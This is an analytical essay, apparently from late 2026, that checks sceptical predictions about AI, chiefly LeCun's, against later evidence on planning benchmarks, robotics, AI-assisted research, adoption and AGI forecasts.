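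Planning depends on predictions of this kind. A robot clearing a table, for example, could pull off the cloth or carry the glasses away first. With a good world model, it could predict that pulling off the cloth would break the glasses, and choose to move them first. LeCun told the New Delhi summit that no AI agent can work without predicting the consequences of its actions, that LLMs cannot do this, and that he saw no alternative to world models.

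The argument about prediction is stronger than the one about data. Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment of vision mostly repeats the last, whereas people write down what they think is worth recording. Blind children are also a problem for the comparison. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun said they get their data through touch. But touch almost certainly supplies much less data than sight, and blind children grow up to reason as well as anyone. This suggests that being able to act on the world matters more than the number of bytes.

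"Text alone" also describes fewer and fewer systems. Minutes before LeCun addressed the Security Council, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, pointed out that the latest models combined language with images, sound and video. Developers also train models by having them attempt programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. If a system trained in these ways reached human level, LeCun could still truthfully say that text alone had not been enough.

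### Sorting the claims

A claim counts as contradicted here if later evidence conflicts with its plain meaning, and as too vague if no likely result could settle it.

| Claim and scope | Who and when | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The systems of the day are far from human intelligence | Marcus and LeCun, 2023 | Stands, for the systems of 2023 |
| AGI is perhaps 50 years away | Marcus, May 2023 | Undecided, but Marcus cut it to 8 to 15 years in 2025 |
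| Current AI cannot "really reason or plan" | LeCun, December 2024 | Contradicted in software and mathematics |
| Current AI is not much more dangerous than search engines | LeCun, December 2024 | Defensible for 2024; untrue of the best models of 2026 |
| LLMs cannot predict consequences, so they cannot run agents | LeCun, February 2026 | Contradicted in software; stands for robots |
| No superintelligence within two years | LeCun, February 2026 | Stands so far; expires in February 2028 |
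| AI will take decades to transform the economy | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Stands so far |
| AI is nowhere close to improving itself | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Partly contradicted |
| Imminent AGI is "effectively proven wrong" | Krishnan, August 2025 | Too vague; he gave no date for "imminent" |
| There is no plausible path to extinction | Ng, December 2023 | Too vague to test |
| Open models will inevitably dominate | LeCun, December 2024 | Too vague; no date or measure |

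Several of these claims described what AI could do at the time, which made them easy to defend but also open to misuse. LeCun's comparison with search engines was close to what NTIA had found about biological weapons a few months before. But less than a year and a half later, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking had alarmed the American government, and an official who had treated LeCun's description of 2024 as a forecast would have been badly prepared.

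Ng's claim is hard to test for a different reason. Humanity has survived to 2026, as he predicted, but somebody who put the risk at 20 per cent over a century would have expected that too. The July attack on Hugging Face weakens his reasoning more than his conclusion, because he had cited the good behaviour of 2023's systems to support his estimate.

### Reasoning and planning

METR measures planning indirectly. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR (2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. The horizon grew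 at least 270-fold in three years.

To complete a 16-hour programming task, a model has to divide up the work, detect its mistakes and change course, because it can't look up the answer. LeCun conceded in New Delhi that LLMs seemed to do more than retrieve information when they wrote code, and perhaps when they did mathematics. That is hard to reconcile with his claim the day before that they cannot predict the consequences of actions, unless he meant only physical actions.

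METR, however, regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, because its test suite has too few tasks that long. A correction in March 2026 also cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 60. If the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its horizon falls to about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the numbers from METR's data.

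The early growth in AI time horizons was also easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of that range, so later models could reach half an hour with only a modest improvement. But the growth from half an hour to 16 hours is still 32-fold, and Fithian found no similar range there in which longer tasks were barely harder.

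The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to LeCun's own standard for intelligence, which he described in New Delhi as the ability to learn new skills very quickly and handle new tasks without training for them. The test puts a player in unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best score by any leading model was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March. In September the foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent using its standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the test in the same way.

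Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, but both are useful to an official who wants to know what a determined user could do. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI, and success in an on-screen game is little evidence that a system could cope in a kitchen. Still, less than seven months after LeCun told ministers and officials in New Delhi that LLMs were a dead end, a system built on an LLM had learned to cope with many situations it had not seen before.

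### Judgement and everyday work

Sceptics have better evidence where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

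LeCun's theory does not explain this weakness well, since people can judge a philosophical argument without knowing how objects fall. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits it better, because they had warned that researchers can measure progress most easily on tasks with right answers. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that the result did not surprise him.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks within the companies. Models succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of task length were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

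Part of this gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of about four times at Google and three times at OpenAI. Employees may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of its progress. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. If that continues, the benchmarks will give governments a steadily worse guide to what AI can do at work.

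### Robots and cars

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up best. In the summer of 2026, nearly three years after he gave senators his dishwasher example, he told a Paris conference that there were still no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which can drive themselves anywhere (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026)). He had overstated the point in New Delhi, saying "we don't even have self-driving cars" when driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities.

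LeCun also said that no car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, despite the millions of hours of recorded driving available. This is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because a company can train its driving system once and copy it to every car. Slow learning is a greater handicap in work that differs between firms, because each firm would have to pay for its own training. His point may therefore be a better reason to expect slow adoption than to think AGI is distant.

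### AI that improves AI

In 2025 Sacks dismissed fears of a rapid take-off, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. In September 2026 Cunningham and co-authors concluded that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining, meaning that the help from each new model did not yet outweigh the extra difficulty of building the next one.

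METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but was very unsure of that figure. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

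METR said its estimate might be too high because the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

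The finding by Cunningham and co-authors may still hold, because a doubled pace does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining. But "nowhere close" is no longer a safe description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

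### Adoption and earnings

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change has held up better than their view of self-improvement. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on responses to the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by about 2031. That would be fast for a new technology, but a firm counts as a user long before it reorganises its work around AI.

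Earnings have changed less. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had little reason to play down the benefits.

In New Delhi, LeCun cited economists who expected AI to raise productivity by perhaps 0.6 per cent a year. Over ten years that would add about 6 per cent to what workers produce in an hour, a large gain but far short of the sudden abundance that some company heads describe. The adoption figures are consistent with this estimate, but also with *AI 2027*, which forecast that AI would spread gradually until strong AGI arrived.

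### Forecasts of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the two numbers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel would have to agree that it had.

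In November 2025, the *AI 2027* team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. Their definition was at least as demanding, so definitions cannot explain the gap of 15 to 20 years. The main disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. In other work, the institute warned that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Other forecasts fall in between. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expected human-level AI in "five to 10 years" (Fortune, 2026). If LeCun meant his "decade or two" at the Security Council as a forecast, even its latest year, 2044, is earlier than the experts' median. He is therefore much more sceptical about LLMs than about AGI. He told a conference near Delhi, "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs" (ThePrint).

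### The record of the bold predictions

People who said AGI was near should be held to the same standard. Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026 was too vague to check. Altman's claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI was also too vague, because he gave neither a date nor a test. Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI as soon as 2027 has a year to run.

*AI 2027* was more specific, so it can be checked more strictly. According to Naam, its original forecast implied that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. METR's last firm measurement was for tasks of 16 hours, and Naam's figures from inside the companies were in minutes, so that part of the forecast was wrong. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's finding about Anthropic to mean that the acceleration of AI research is several months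 ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, since *AI 2027* may have overestimated how much work AI could do alone and underestimated how much it would help people already doing the research.

LeCun replied to all such forecasts that people had predicted four or five times since the 1950s that human-level AI would arrive within ten years, and had been wrong each time. That record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't prove the next forecast wrong, because the same argument could have been made the year before any real breakthrough. His own claim that superintelligence will not arrive within two years can be checked in February 2028, a month before OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.
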